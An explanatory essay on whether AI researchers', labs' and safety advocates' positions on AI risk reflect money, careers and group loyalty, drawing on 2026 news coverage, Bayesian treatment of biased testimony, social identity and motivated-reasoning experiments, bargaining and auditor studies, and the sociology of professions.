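# Do AI Researchers' and Companies' Positions on Safety Follow Their Interests and Group Loyalties?

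## What counts as a safety position, an interest and a group

Researchers, companies and campaigners disagree about how dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) is and what governments and developers should do about it. Many also have an explanation for their opponents' views, usually involving money, career or group loyalty. Some of these explanations may be right, but testing them requires a clear idea of what a safety position is, what counts as an interest in holding one, and which groups the people involved belong to.

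The charge that AI companies' safety warnings serve their own interests intensified in September 2026, when the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic said that AI models had become dangerous enough to need regulation and independent testing before release. Both firms are frontier labs (companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models), and both plan to sell shares to the public. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, linked the warnings to those listings and to the coming US midterm elections. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argued that a warning of extinction can double as an advertisement for the technology's power. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded DeepLearning.AI, argued in a speech covered by NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'*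 (2026) that talk of extinction brings publicity, convinces investors that the product is powerful, and helps persuade governments to block free models that compete with paid ones. The last of these would be regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry rather than the public. A year earlier, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

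Some critics think the companies play up some risks and play down others. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of extinction draws attention away from present dangers, such as military AI systems that already kill people.

Safety researchers face a similar accusation. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of rich donors and the groups they fund. He relied on the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced more than $1 billion of spending on extreme AI risks to a small circle of philanthropists. In a 2023 essay for his venture capital firm, a16z, Marc Andreessen wrote that AI safety experts and AI ethicists "are paid to be doomers". Sacks and Andreessen also invest in technology, so the same suspicion applies to them.

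### Belief, preference, speech and conduct

A safety position consists of what a person believes about AI's dangers, what they want done about them, what they say in public and what they do. The events around Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, include examples of all four. Evidence of belief comes from a private staff chat, where an Anthropic employee wrote that Coxon's warning was "what we've all been saying", according to a New York Times report reprinted in The Irish Times. Employees of several labs expressed a policy preference when they urged executives to pause development until proper safeguards exist. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a public statement when he published an essay calling for slower progress. Coxon's resignation and OpenAI's pause in training its most advanced models were actions.

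People's beliefs about AI risk often don't match what they say in public, and people with the same beliefs can want different policies. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for regulation, said that people had long avoided speaking in public for fear of seeming alarmist, so silence from a lab was poor evidence of what its staff thought. Of two researchers who both put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, one may want everybody to stop, while the other wants the most careful company to stay in front.

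Belief is the hardest part to observe, because outsiders have to infer it from the other three. This is harder still for companies, because only the people in a company have beliefs, and they may disagree. "Anthropic believes" is therefore best read as a claim about what its leaders believe or about its official policy.

An interest can affect one part of a safety position without affecting the others. Money may change what an executive tells investors but not what she thinks. It may also change what she thinks without her noticing.

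### Money, profession and organisation

Perceived interest is what a person or organisation thinks it stands to gain or lose, whether or not the estimate is right.

Material interest is money at stake, such as salary, equity, grants or market share. An OpenAI employee who owns shares has a material interest in a successful stock market listing. Professional interest concerns the standing, autonomy, jobs and research agenda of an occupation or field. According to an article in Undark, persuading the public that AI could end human existence is an effective way for AI scientists to show that their work is important. Organisational interest is what an organisation needs to survive, grow and run its own affairs. Experts and former government evaluators who spoke to the Associated Press saw this interest in the labs' apparent attempt to set the terms of their own safety protocols. A non-profit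 that depends on a handful of donors also has organisational interests.

It is much easier to find an interest than to say which way it pushes. Extinction warnings may impress investors, as Ng says, but they may also frighten customers, invite regulation and irritate politicians. Dir.bg's *Вашингтон към лидерите на ИИ индустрията*, a Bulgarian article that draws on reporting by Axios, describes American lawmakers, some of them keen supporters of AI adoption, who have lost patience with company chiefs for making such statements. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips AI runs on, has called the warnings "made up", which could also be explained by profit. An explanation that attributes both alarm and reassurance to profit can't be tested, because it fits either position. A testable charge has to name the person or firm, the interest, the part of the position it affects and the direction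 of the effect, preferably before anyone looks at the evidence.

### Who the groups are

Group membership can affect people's positions even when nobody gains anything. Social identity is the part of a person's self-image that comes from belonging to a group. Organisational identification is the feeling that an employer's successes and failures are one's own. Psychologists call it identity-protective cognition when people judge evidence in a way that keeps them in good standing with their group.

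Frontier-lab staff are the engineers, researchers and managers at firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The companies are a separate group, because an employee can want a pause in AI development that the employer rejects. Academic machine-learning researchers work at universities on programs that learn from data, as current AI systems do.

The AI safety community consists of researchers and advocates who focus on severe risks from advanced AI, including loss of control and human extinction. Much of its money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Prominent donors include Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, an early employee of Skype.

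The AI ethics community concentrates on present harms such as bias, surveillance and unaccountable use. Many of its members think the safety community's agenda crowds out their own. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), a position paper close to this community, warns that a focus on humanity's survival can seem neutral while it draws attention away from immediate effects that are harder to measure. Another AlgorithmWatch article, *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, goes further and treats the extinction framing as a lobbying success for industry.

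Advocates of faster development want people to build and use AI quickly, with few new rules. Andreessen and Sacks belong here.

People and money often move between these groups. Evan Hubinger, who said in September 2026 that he saw a greater than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade, is both a safety researcher and an Anthropic employee. Anthropic took early investment from Moskovitz and Tallinn (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), so two leading safety donors have also backed a frontier lab. Shoker went from OpenAI to a research centre at Berkeley, and her criticism resembles that of the ethicists. Surveys tend to hide this overlap. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts which description best fitted their current work, with academia, industry and AI safety as the main options, so someone in Hubinger's job would have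 to pick one.

### Five explanations for a match

If lab employees are less worried about AI than academics are, and being less worried suits their interests, at least five processes could have produced the match, alone or together, and each should leave different evidence.

| Explanation | What happens | Pattern it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | People with a given view choose, or employers choose them for, a given job or group | The gap exists on the first day, and the same people keep their views as the years pass |
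| Influence | The job or group changes the views of people already in it | Newcomers resemble outsiders and then move towards their colleagues |
| Different information | Members see evidence that others lack | Views move when the evidence arrives, in whichever direction it points, and the gap shrinks once outsiders see it too |
| Strategic speech | People say what serves them and believe something else | Public statements differ from private ones and change with the audience |
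| Coincidence with the merits | The position that pays is also the better-supported one | Well-informed people without the interest reach the same view, and holders keep it when their interest reverses |

Selection can create a wide gap in opinion between lab researchers and others without anyone changing their mind. If 400 of 1,000 researchers worry about AI, and 10% of the worried and 20% of the rest join frontier labs, then 40 of the 160 researchers in the labs are worried (25%), compared with 360 of the 840 outside (43%). The odds that a lab researcher is worried equal the odds in the whole pool multiplied by the ratio of the two joining rates: (400/600) × (10%/20%) = 1/3, or one worried researcher for every three who are not.

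A lab with a reputation for caution can reverse the selection effect by attracting more of the people who are worried about AI. If 20% of 400 worried people and 10% of 600 others join, 80 of the lab's 140 people are worried (57%), compared with 37% of those outside. Something like this may have happened at Anthropic, whose founders were a faction at OpenAI that wanted more emphasis on safety. Averaging across labs could therefore combine opposite selection effects and largely hide both.

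Selection also happens when people leave. If 20 of the 40 worried employees in the original example resign, the worried share drops from 25% to 14%, and long-serving staff will look calmer than recent recruits. Anyone who surveyed the lab on a single day could easily mistake this for influence. To tell selection from influence, a researcher has to follow the same individuals over time, including those who leave.

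AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* applies the idea to forecasts. People who expect rapid progress seem more likely to enter AI, and more likely still to work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches human abilities in every area. In an older collection of predictions, the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median AI researcher in other areas. AI Impacts concedes that it is hard to rule out expertise as the cause. Expecting AI soon is also different from thinking it safe, so the finding doesn't show which way selection shifts views on danger.

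Lab staff have information that outsiders lack. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that the big labs are working with unreleased models, so an employee and a critic may be judging different systems. But experts can lack relevant knowledge too. Field found that the experts who knew least about concepts from safety research were the least concerned. The link was weak. Familiarity with "instrumental convergence" (the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation) had a correlation of only −0.23 with the view that people overstate catastrophic risks. Worried people may also read more about what worries them. When Field gave participants a short text on AI, their opinions barely changed. This is slight evidence against information being the main cause of their views, although one passage provides little information.

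Most accusations in the public dispute assume strategic speech. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post from October 2026, objects that AI company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Amodei was debating the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, before he worked in the technology industry. Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI. This is good evidence that they did not invent the belief to raise money. It is much weaker evidence about why they speak up more in some months than others, or why they favour particular rules, since those are separate parts of their positions. The early warnings are also consistent with selection, because people who thought AI would be enormously powerful had more reason than most to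 start an AI company.

A position can serve its holder's interests and also be correct, without any hidden process linking the two. A seat belt maker profits from the belief that car crashes kill people, which is true. Astral Codex Ten argues for this kind of coincidence on the grounds that experts outside AI companies worry as much as those inside, a claim that surveys comparing employers can test.

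### Motives and the weight of testimony

The genetic fallacy is concluding that a belief is false because of how someone came to hold it. People on opposite sides of the AI dispute have warned against it. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that wealthy people's agreement that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it". Andreessen wrote that questioning people's motives is not enough and that one should consider the arguments on their merits, though later in the same essay he called concern about AI risk a cult.

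Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that critics faulted an AI Impacts survey of AI researchers partly for its authors' ties to effective altruism. Katja Grace, one of those authors, replied that such criticism was probably hard to prevent, and that she had herself written up the counterarguments to the idea that AI will drive humanity extinct. Her ties are a reason to examine the sampling and the wording of the questions closely, but the survey's quality depends on those methods, whoever ran it.

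Most people cannot check technical claims about AI themselves, so they have to decide whom to trust, and motives are relevant to that decision. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can choose between rival experts. He argues that a novice who has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no such evidence about the other and nothing else to go on should trust the other more. The biased expert need not be lying, since interests can distort sincere opinions. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors.

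How much to discount an expert's claim depends on a ratio that Goldman takes from Bayesian probability. It is the chance that she would endorse the claim if it were true, divided by the chance that she would endorse it if it were false. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. A disinterested engineer would call it dangerous 80% of the time if it were and 20% of the time if it weren't. The ratio is 4, so her warning raises the listener's estimate to 50%. If she had a reason to sound the alarm, those figures might rise to 90% and 60%. The ratio would then be 1.5, and her warning would raise the estimate only to about 27%. If she would warn no matter what, the ratio would be 1 and the estimate would stay at 20%. Her warning isn't evidence that the model is safe in any of these cases, and treating it as such because of her motive would be the genetic fallacy.

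An incentive to keep quiet has the opposite effect. Suppose warning would cost the engineer money, and she would warn 40% of the time if the model were dangerous and 5% of the time if it weren't. The ratio is then 8, and the listener's estimate that the model is dangerous rises to 67%. How much weight a warning deserves therefore depends heavily on whether alarm helps or hurts the companies, which Ng and Astral Codex Ten disagree about.

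Goldman applies the same reasoning to experts who agree with each other. If expert X already believes a claim H, the agreement of a second expert Y adds weight only when

P(Y believes H | X believes H, H true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, H false).

A blind follower's agreement adds no evidence, because he would agree whether the person he follows was right or wrong. Agreement from someone only partly independent still adds some evidence if he is somewhat more likely to agree when the other person is right. The Irish Times describes lab employees who share private chats, dinners and open letters. Their views partly reflect one another's, so agreement among ten of them is weaker evidence than agreement among ten people who investigated separately. The same may be true of safety groups with the same donors and investors who repeat one another's arguments.

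Goldman considers a bias shared by a whole field more serious than an individual's financial interest, because it is harder for a novice to see. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that public debate about AI has this problem, because interviewers defer to people from the industry, whether they promise wonders or predict doom, and either ignore other critics or label them sceptics. The article quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who objects to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Sociologists use the term boundary-work for when people draw a line between what they count as real expertise and everything else, to the benefit of those inside the line. Bender may be right, but she also has a professional interest in the complaint, because her own discipline would gain standing if reporters drew the line more widely.

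## Experiments on group membership and self-interest

When people choose their own employers, it is hard to tell whether a job has changed their views. Experimenters can avoid this problem by assigning people to two sides at random and showing both sides the same evidence. If the two sides judge it differently, the assignment caused the difference, unless it arose by chance. Psychologists and economists have run such experiments since about 1970 with schoolboys, students and people playing the parties to a lawsuit. But some of the best-known studies of identity and evidence did not assign people to groups, so their results are harder to interpret.

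### How groups become rivals

An older theory explains group conflict by interests. Muzafer Sherif, who studied boys at holiday camps, thought groups turn hostile when they compete for something only one of them can have. Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, accepted that this happens but thought the theory left too much out. It implies that a group at the bottom of a hierarchy should resent the group at the top, but many such groups had for long periods thought well of the people above them and badly of themselves.

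Tajfel and Turner's own account, social identity theory, starts with categorisation, in which people sort others into groups and place themselves in one. The next stage is identification, in which they make membership part of their self-image. Being labelled a member by outsiders isn't enough for this, although it may become enough over time. The third stage is comparison. People want to think well of themselves, and part of their self-image now depends on how their group compares with others, so they look for ways in which it is better. They compare it only with groups that seem relevant, often because those groups are similar or close by.

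When a group compares badly with another, its members' self-image is threatened. They can respond by leaving for a better-regarded group, comparing themselves with a weaker one, or competing directly with the stronger one. They can also change the terms of the comparison. In one study, children who had worse materials than their rivals for building a hut turned their attention to what they could build around it. High-status groups can also feel threatened when their position starts to look undeserved or unstable.

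Whether people leave a group or try to repair its reputation depends largely on how easy it is to leave. If AI researchers can change employers easily, the theory predicts that many who are unhappy with their lab's reputation will quit instead of trying to repair it. Group feeling would then affect who stays at the lab.

In one experiment, Turner had 144 male undergraduates, some studying arts and others science, discuss a topic in teams of three and then rate their own team's work and another team's. The discussion was supposedly a test of verbal intelligence, which the arts students thought important for people like them and the science students did not. The arts students favoured their own teams more than the science students did. On some measures, students were also more biased against another team from their own field than against a team from the other field. Tajfel and Turner admit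 that the results were complicated. If they hold more generally, the fiercest rivalry should arise between similar groups that pride themselves on the same thing. The AI safety and AI ethics communities are a plausible example, since both claim to protect people from AI.

### Groups with nothing in common

Tajfel wanted to find out how little it takes for people to favour their own group. *Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, describes how he and his colleagues asked boys of 14 and 15 to guess the number of dots on a screen, or to choose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky. The experimenters then told each boy privately that he was an overestimator, for example, or belonged to the Klee group, but they had assigned the boys at random.

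Each boy then divided points between two others, whom he knew only by code number and group. He could never give points to himself. According to Lumen Learning's textbook account, the two recipients could both be from his group, both from the other group, or one from each, and the boys believed the points would decide how much everyone was paid.

The choices forced boys to choose between competing aims. For example, a row of options might run from 7 points for a member of a boy's own group and 1 for a member of the other, through 13 points each, to 19 for his own group's member and 25 for the other. The last option gives his group the most points and the two boys the highest combined total. The middle option is fair. The first makes sense only if he cares about the gap between the groups, because it puts his group 6 points ahead but gives it 12 fewer points than the last option.

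The boys consistently favoured their own groups. Fairness influenced them too, but Tajfel and Turner report that participants cared more about being ahead of the other group than about how much their own group received. The boys had never met as groups, had no history of hostility and gained nothing personally from their choices.

Critics have offered other explanations for the favouritism. One is that the boys may just have liked people with similar tastes. Billig and Tajfel tested this by telling participants that the groups were random, and they still found favouritism. Gerard and Hoyt suggested that the boys were trying to please the experimenters, who had divided them into groups, kept mentioning the groups, and so presumably wanted them to compete. Tajfel and Turner replied that participants' later reports showed no shared idea of how they were supposed to behave. Only a tiny minority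 had any idea of the hypothesis, and those who did didn't always conform to it. Tajfel and Turner also asked why a hint about groups should make people compete, when they could have shared fairly or worked together to get as much money as possible from the experimenters.

This reply is a large concession. If people compete because they learned from their culture that groups compete, the experiments may have revealed a learned rule instead of a need for self-esteem. Later evidence gives some support for this. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues cite a review of four decades of studies in which reminders of loyalty or competition increased favouritism and reminders of equality reduced it. They also describe a study that found favouritism in all 20 countries it covered, though much more in some than in others.

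Self-interest may also play a part. Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues argued that participants favour their own group because they expect its members to favour them in return. When Turner had people divide rewards between themselves and somebody else, they kept relatively less if the other person belonged to their group. Simple greed fits this result less well than Yamagishi's explanation does, because people who expect favours in return have a reason to be generous to their own group.

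These experiments measured how people treat each other. A boy can give his own group extra points without changing his mind about any question of fact. To draw conclusions about views on AI risk, researchers have to show that group membership affects how people judge evidence.

### Gamers and research on violent games

Research on whether violent video games make people aggressive concerns players as a group, and many players see the findings as an insult. Nauroth, Gollwitzer and colleagues (2015), in *Social Identity Threat Motivates Science-Discrediting Online Comments*, recruited 655 people through a university mailing list and asked them to help choose material for a new science blog. Everybody read summaries of two studies, one concluding that violent games increase aggression and the other that they don't. One summary described a behavioural experiment and the other a brain-scanning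 study. The experimenters varied which method went with which conclusion, so that neither conclusion always had the better-looking method.

The more strongly people identified as gamers, the worse they rated the study that found harm (a correlation of 0.29). Identification was almost unrelated to how they rated the reassuring study (−0.04). Strong identifiers also wrote more criticism of the methods of the study that found harm, although this correlation was only 0.16. They weren't noticeably more likely to attack it in other ways, such as calling its authors incompetent. So when people defend their group, their criticism may look like a careful review of a study's methods.

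Nauroth and colleagues could not randomly assign people to be long-time gamers, so they measured how strongly people identified as gamers. Strong identifiers may have differed from the rest in other ways. To test whether threat to the group was responsible, the researchers ran a further experiment in which 459 people solved easy word puzzles and read the study that found harm. They told one randomly chosen third that gamers on average did better than the general population at such puzzles. They told another third that they had personally done well, and gave the rest no feedback.

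Among people who received no feedback, each extra point on a six-point scale of identification with gamers multiplied the odds of posting a purely negative comment, rather than a mixed comment or none, by 1.71. Among people who had just heard that gamers were good at puzzles, this link disappeared. Personal praise made people less negative overall but did not change the link with identification. This fits the theory well, because people whose group already looked good had less need to defend it. But praise for gamers had no detectable effect on how people rated the study, so it may have changed what they said in public more than what they thought.

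*Gamers against science* (2014), an earlier paper by the same group, found that people who identified strongly as gamers extended their low opinion of one study to the whole field of violent-games research. They did so partly because they felt the research stigmatised gamers, and partly out of anger. *Threat and Enhancement* (Lynch, Erxleben and Perreault, 2023) similarly found that people with a stronger gamer identity felt worse after a message that devalued gamers in connection with a mass shooting.

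Even here, self-interest and group identity are hard to separate. Nauroth and colleagues acknowledge that some gamers may have attacked the research because they feared it would lead to sales bans.

### Identity or prior belief

Dan Kahan, a legal scholar at Yale, has done the most to develop the idea of identity-protective cognition, which he argues can be sensible for the individual. One person's mistaken view on gun control doesn't affect gun policy, but she may lose her friends' respect if she disagrees with them. She therefore has more reason to agree with her group than to be right, and if she is good at reasoning, she can use that skill to find grounds for agreeing.

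In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan and colleagues asked about 1,100 American adults what a small table of results implied. In one version, 223 people who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while among people who didn't use it, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Only 75% of users improved, compared with 84% of non-users, although the large number 223 makes the cream look effective. In another version, the same numbers described crime in cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns.

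People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream problem whatever their politics. On the handgun problem, they did better mainly when the right answer supported their political side, and the gap between liberals and conservatives was widest among the most numerate. If the same is true of AI researchers, the ablest ones at a lab or a safety organisation might be the best at explaining away unwelcome results. But replications have had mixed results. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no link between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large, representative US sample.

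Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and Rand made a more basic objection to the design. Liberals and conservatives differed in their beliefs about guns before the experiment, as well as in their loyalties. A result that threatens a conservative's group will usually also contradict what she thinks is true. Even people who only want to get the answer right are rightly more suspicious of surprising results, so a difference between the parties doesn't show that anybody was protecting an identity.

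A little probability shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that two people agree that 80% of studies are sound, that a sound study gets the right answer 90% of the time, and that an unsound one is no better than a coin toss. One of them is 90% sure that violent games are harmless, and the other is 90% sure that they do harm. Both read a study that finds harm. For the first reader, the chance that the study is sound falls to

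(0.8 × 0.18) / (0.8 × 0.18 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 59%,

where 0.18 is the chance, on her beliefs, that a sound study would find harm. For the second reader that chance is 0.82, and the probability that the study is sound rises to about 87%. The two now disagree sharply about the quality of the same research, and neither has any motive except accuracy. Somebody with long-held views about AI risk could react in the same way to a new safety evaluation.

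In this example, though, both readers move towards the study's conclusion. The sceptic's estimate of the chance that games do harm rises from 10% to about 34%. *When the Shot Backfires* (2025) provides a test of that prediction. In its two experiments, 1,576 people gave their views on video games before and after reading research summaries. People who played few violent games moved towards whatever the research concluded. Heavy players stuck to their view that games don't increase aggression. The heaviest players, after reading that games increase aggression, came to believe that games reduce it. Prior beliefs alone don't easily explain a move away from the research's conclusion. An accuracy-minded reader would react that way only if she thought researchers were more likely to report harm when there was none.

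Other results are less clear. *Gamers against science* found that conflict between the research and participants' attitudes or gaming preferences did not account for the effect of identification. But *The high score of bias*, a preprint that also reports two experiments, with 1,576 people in total, traced habitual players' low opinion of researchers to disagreement with the researchers' conclusions. Prior beliefs would produce the same disagreement. Identity probably has some effect of its own on how gamers judge research, but studies that don't measure prior beliefs will tend to exaggerate it.

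### The mock lawsuit

The objection about prior beliefs is much weaker when experimenters assign people a side in a dispute they have never heard of. The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer. Autor (2006) describes the procedure in detail in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*.

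Two participants read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. Each wrote down what a neutral person would think was a fair settlement, and guessed what a real judge had awarded after seeing the same material. A guess within $5,000 of the award earned a $1 bonus, which gave participants a reason to guess honestly. The two then had 30 minutes to settle. The defendant paid from a $10 fund, with $1 standing for $10,000 in the case. Every five minutes without a deal cost each side $5,000 in legal fees. If they never agreed, each side paid a total of $25,000 in fees, and the defendant also paid the judge's award of $30,560.

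They had a great deal of room to agree. A plaintiff who held out for the judge would end up with $5,560 after fees, and a defendant who did so would lose $55,560, so any early settlement between those amounts left both better off. More generally, if the plaintiff expects an award of *P*, the defendant expects one of *D*, and each would pay fees of *F* by going to the judge, a deal that suits both exists only when

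*P* − *D* < 2*F*.

At the start, a deal was therefore possible even if their expectations differed by almost $50,000. Each failed round reduced that margin by $10,000.

The experimenters varied when people learned which side they were on. Some learned it before they read the testimony, and others only after they had read it, judged what was fair and guessed the award. Of the pairs who knew from the start, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of the others.

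Earlier experiments by the same researchers had found that people with exaggerated expectations settled less often, but the expectations may not have been the cause, since a combative person might both overrate her case and refuse to compromise. In this experiment, the researchers controlled whether participants learned their side before or after reading the evidence. Everyone eventually had a side and the same money to gain from hard bargaining, so the groups differed only in whether they had read the evidence as partisans. Autor notes that timing no longer seemed to matter once the analysis accounted for how far apart the two sides' perceptions were. The researchers' explanation is that people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to revise an unbiased estimate they have already made. The difference between the groups therefore reflects influence rather than selection, and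 it emerged in less than an afternoon.

The effect may be smaller than it first appeared. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a laboratory, with participants using computers. People who knew their side beforehand again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller, and one statistical analysis favoured the conclusion that there was no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still judged the replication a success, partly because the effect seemed to come entirely from how much weight people gave to arguments for their own side. Together, the two experiments are decent evidence that the bias exists, but they leave its size uncertain.

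It also seems possible to reduce the bias. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1998) asked some participants to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. According to Autor, these participants were much less biased.

Outside the laboratory, the same researchers studied pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, asking each side which other districts made a fair comparison. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reports that the bias appeared there too. The study answers one objection to using student volunteers, because these were real negotiators with real money at stake. But they had not been assigned to their sides, and Autor points out that they may have answered strategically.

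### Auditors

Participants in the mock lawsuit were parties to the case. An employee who assesses her company's product is more like an auditor, who checks a company's accounts on behalf of outsiders but is paid by the company. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) examined judgement in that position by comparing people's public statements with their private estimates. Affiliation with an interested party shifted people's judgements towards that party, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Because the public and private judgements agreed, Moore and his colleagues concluded that participants believed their own biased assessments.

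If biased experts were speaking strategically and privately knew better, rewarding them for accuracy would have brought out their real opinion, but in these experiments it didn't. So if an outsider asks an AI executive whether she really believes what she says, she may honestly answer yes even if her interests have affected the belief.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman suggest that memory is part of the explanation, because arguments someone has made in one role come to mind more easily in the next. Their example is an auditor who tells a client that her firm can help it succeed, and later reports on whether the client can stay in business. A lab researcher could face the same problem if she helps make the case for releasing a model and then assesses its risks. So could someone at a safety organisation who writes a grant application about a danger and then evaluates the evidence for it.

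### Predictions for AI researchers

Theories of social identity, self-serving judgement and prior belief all predict that lab staff and safety advocates will judge evidence differently, but they make different predictions about what happens when somebody joins either group.

| Explanation | She joins a frontier lab | She joins a safety organisation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social identity | She finds more fault with research that makes the lab look bad as she grows more attached to it | She finds more fault with research that makes the organisation's warnings look foolish as she grows more attached to it | Strongly and weakly attached staff judge such research alike |
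| Self-serving judgement | She sincerely gives more weight to findings that protect her salary, her equity or a planned release | She sincerely gives more weight to findings that protect the organisation's grants and its reason to exist | Staff with a lot to lose and staff with little to lose judge alike |
| Prior belief | She judges evidence much as she did before | She judges evidence much as she did before | Her judgements of comparable evidence shift after she joins |

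Group identity and self-interest often favour the same position. Tajfel and Turner thought the two were nearly impossible to separate in most natural settings, and gave the example of workers who defend being paid more than another group. The higher pay brings prestige, but probably practical advantages too. Some AI careers do separate identity from interest. A researcher who resigns in anger but keeps her shares no longer identifies with the lab, though she still profits if it succeeds. If she then judges its safety work more harshly, her attachment to the lab probably mattered more than her equity. A contractor who is proud to work there but owns no shares provides the opposite test.

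The effect of group identity also depends on what the group takes pride in, so its direction is harder to predict than the effect of money. Staff at a lab known for caution may welcome evidence that AI is dangerous, because it suggests that they were right to worry. The same staff might react badly to a study showing that their safety tests don't work. Staff at a lab that prides itself on building useful products quickly could have the opposite reactions. A test of the theory therefore has to establish first what the staff are proud of.

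In the mock lawsuit, people who formed a view before they had a side were less influenced by that side. This suggests that researchers who join a lab after years of thinking about AI risk will change their views less than graduates who first study the question as employees. A research team could test this by asking job candidates to assess published safety evaluations before they receive offers, and comparable ones a year later. Including unsuccessful candidates would help to show whether any change came from the job or just from another year of news about AI.

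It is uncertain how much of this applies to AI researchers. The participants were mainly schoolboys, students and ordinary players of video games. According to Autor, the limits of the lawsuit experiments include inexperienced participants, low stakes and the chance that people did what they thought the experimenters wanted. The finding most likely to apply is that having a side can quickly alter sincere judgement, even when very little is at stake, though the effects would probably differ in size. Equity worth a fortune is a stronger temptation than a few dollars, but a researcher whose reputation depends on being right also has more reason to be careful and has colleagues who will point out her mistakes.

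AI researchers can also test many claims themselves, which gamers reading about brain scans could not, and this should make them less biased on the claims they can test. A lab can check within days whether a model can carry out a particular hacking task, so a researcher whose loyalties lead her to the wrong answer will soon be corrected. A forecast that AI will cause a catastrophe within 20 years cannot be checked that quickly. If interests and loyalties affect researchers' judgement, labs and safety organisations should therefore differ more on such forecasts than on measured capabilities.

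## Sociological studies of AI research communities

Experimenters can assign a student to a side for an afternoon, but AI researchers have usually spent years in their field, and their jobs, friendships and reputations may depend on it. Sociologists study these researchers through interviews, documents and records of who works with whom. Because they can't assign researchers to groups at random, they can rarely prove that membership caused a belief. But they can show who would gain if the belief spread, how a group recruits, and how much its members work with people who disagree with them.

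### How occupations lay claim to problems

The sociologist Magali Sarfatti Larson thought that occupations such as medicine became professions through a collective "professional project". Members of an occupation standardise their knowledge so that they can teach and examine newcomers. They then persuade the state and the public that only people with this training should do the work, which gives them a protected market and a higher social position. On this account, doctors who say that only doctors should prescribe drugs protect their own incomes as well as their patients, even if they think only of the patients.

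The sociologist Andrew Abbott thought that earlier writers had concentrated on how professions organise themselves and neglected the work they do. In *Jurisdictional Conflicts* (1986), an article on American and English lawyers, he argued that professions compete for control of work and that this competition is the main fact in their history. He used "jurisdiction" to mean an occupation's recognised claim to define and handle a kind of problem. According to the textbook chapter *Boundary work and social closure*, Abbott thought that professions compete over new areas of expertise as well as established ones. Expertise on the dangers of AI is one of these new areas.

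Abbott's *The System of Professions* divides professional work into diagnosis (deciding what kind of problem it is), inference (working out what follows) and treatment (acting on it). Control over diagnosis is especially valuable, because naming a problem largely settles who should treat it. A miserable employee may need a doctor if he is depressed, but a trade union may be more use if he is miserable because he works 70 hours a week.

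Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, argued that scientists describe science to the public in ways that gain them authority and jobs, deny both to rivals, and keep politicians out of research. One of his examples is John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in London when British scientists had few career opportunities. Tyndall's rivals were the clergy and engineers. The clergy had great influence over education and claimed that national prayers had helped to cure the Prince of Wales of typhoid. Engineers, many of them self-taught, had built steam engines and telegraphs without much apparent help from science.

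Tyndall presented science as practical and based on evidence when he was competing with the clergy. He encouraged a proposal for the nation to pray for the patients of one hospital so that investigators could compare death rates before and after, though nobody carried it out. When he was competing with engineers, he presented science as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake. Both descriptions were true, but he chose between them according to his rival. One sign of boundary-work is therefore that people describe their field differently depending on whom they are competing with.

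Gieryn also discussed two theories of why groups adopt the ideas they do. In interest theories, groups use ideas to compete for advantage, while in strain theories they use them to cope with conflicting demands. Following the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, he thought that the same ideas could serve both purposes. A researcher who believes that AI could kill everyone and also helps to build it is under obvious strain. She may feel better if she believes that careful people need to stay at the front of the race, and that belief also suits her employer, whether or not it is true.

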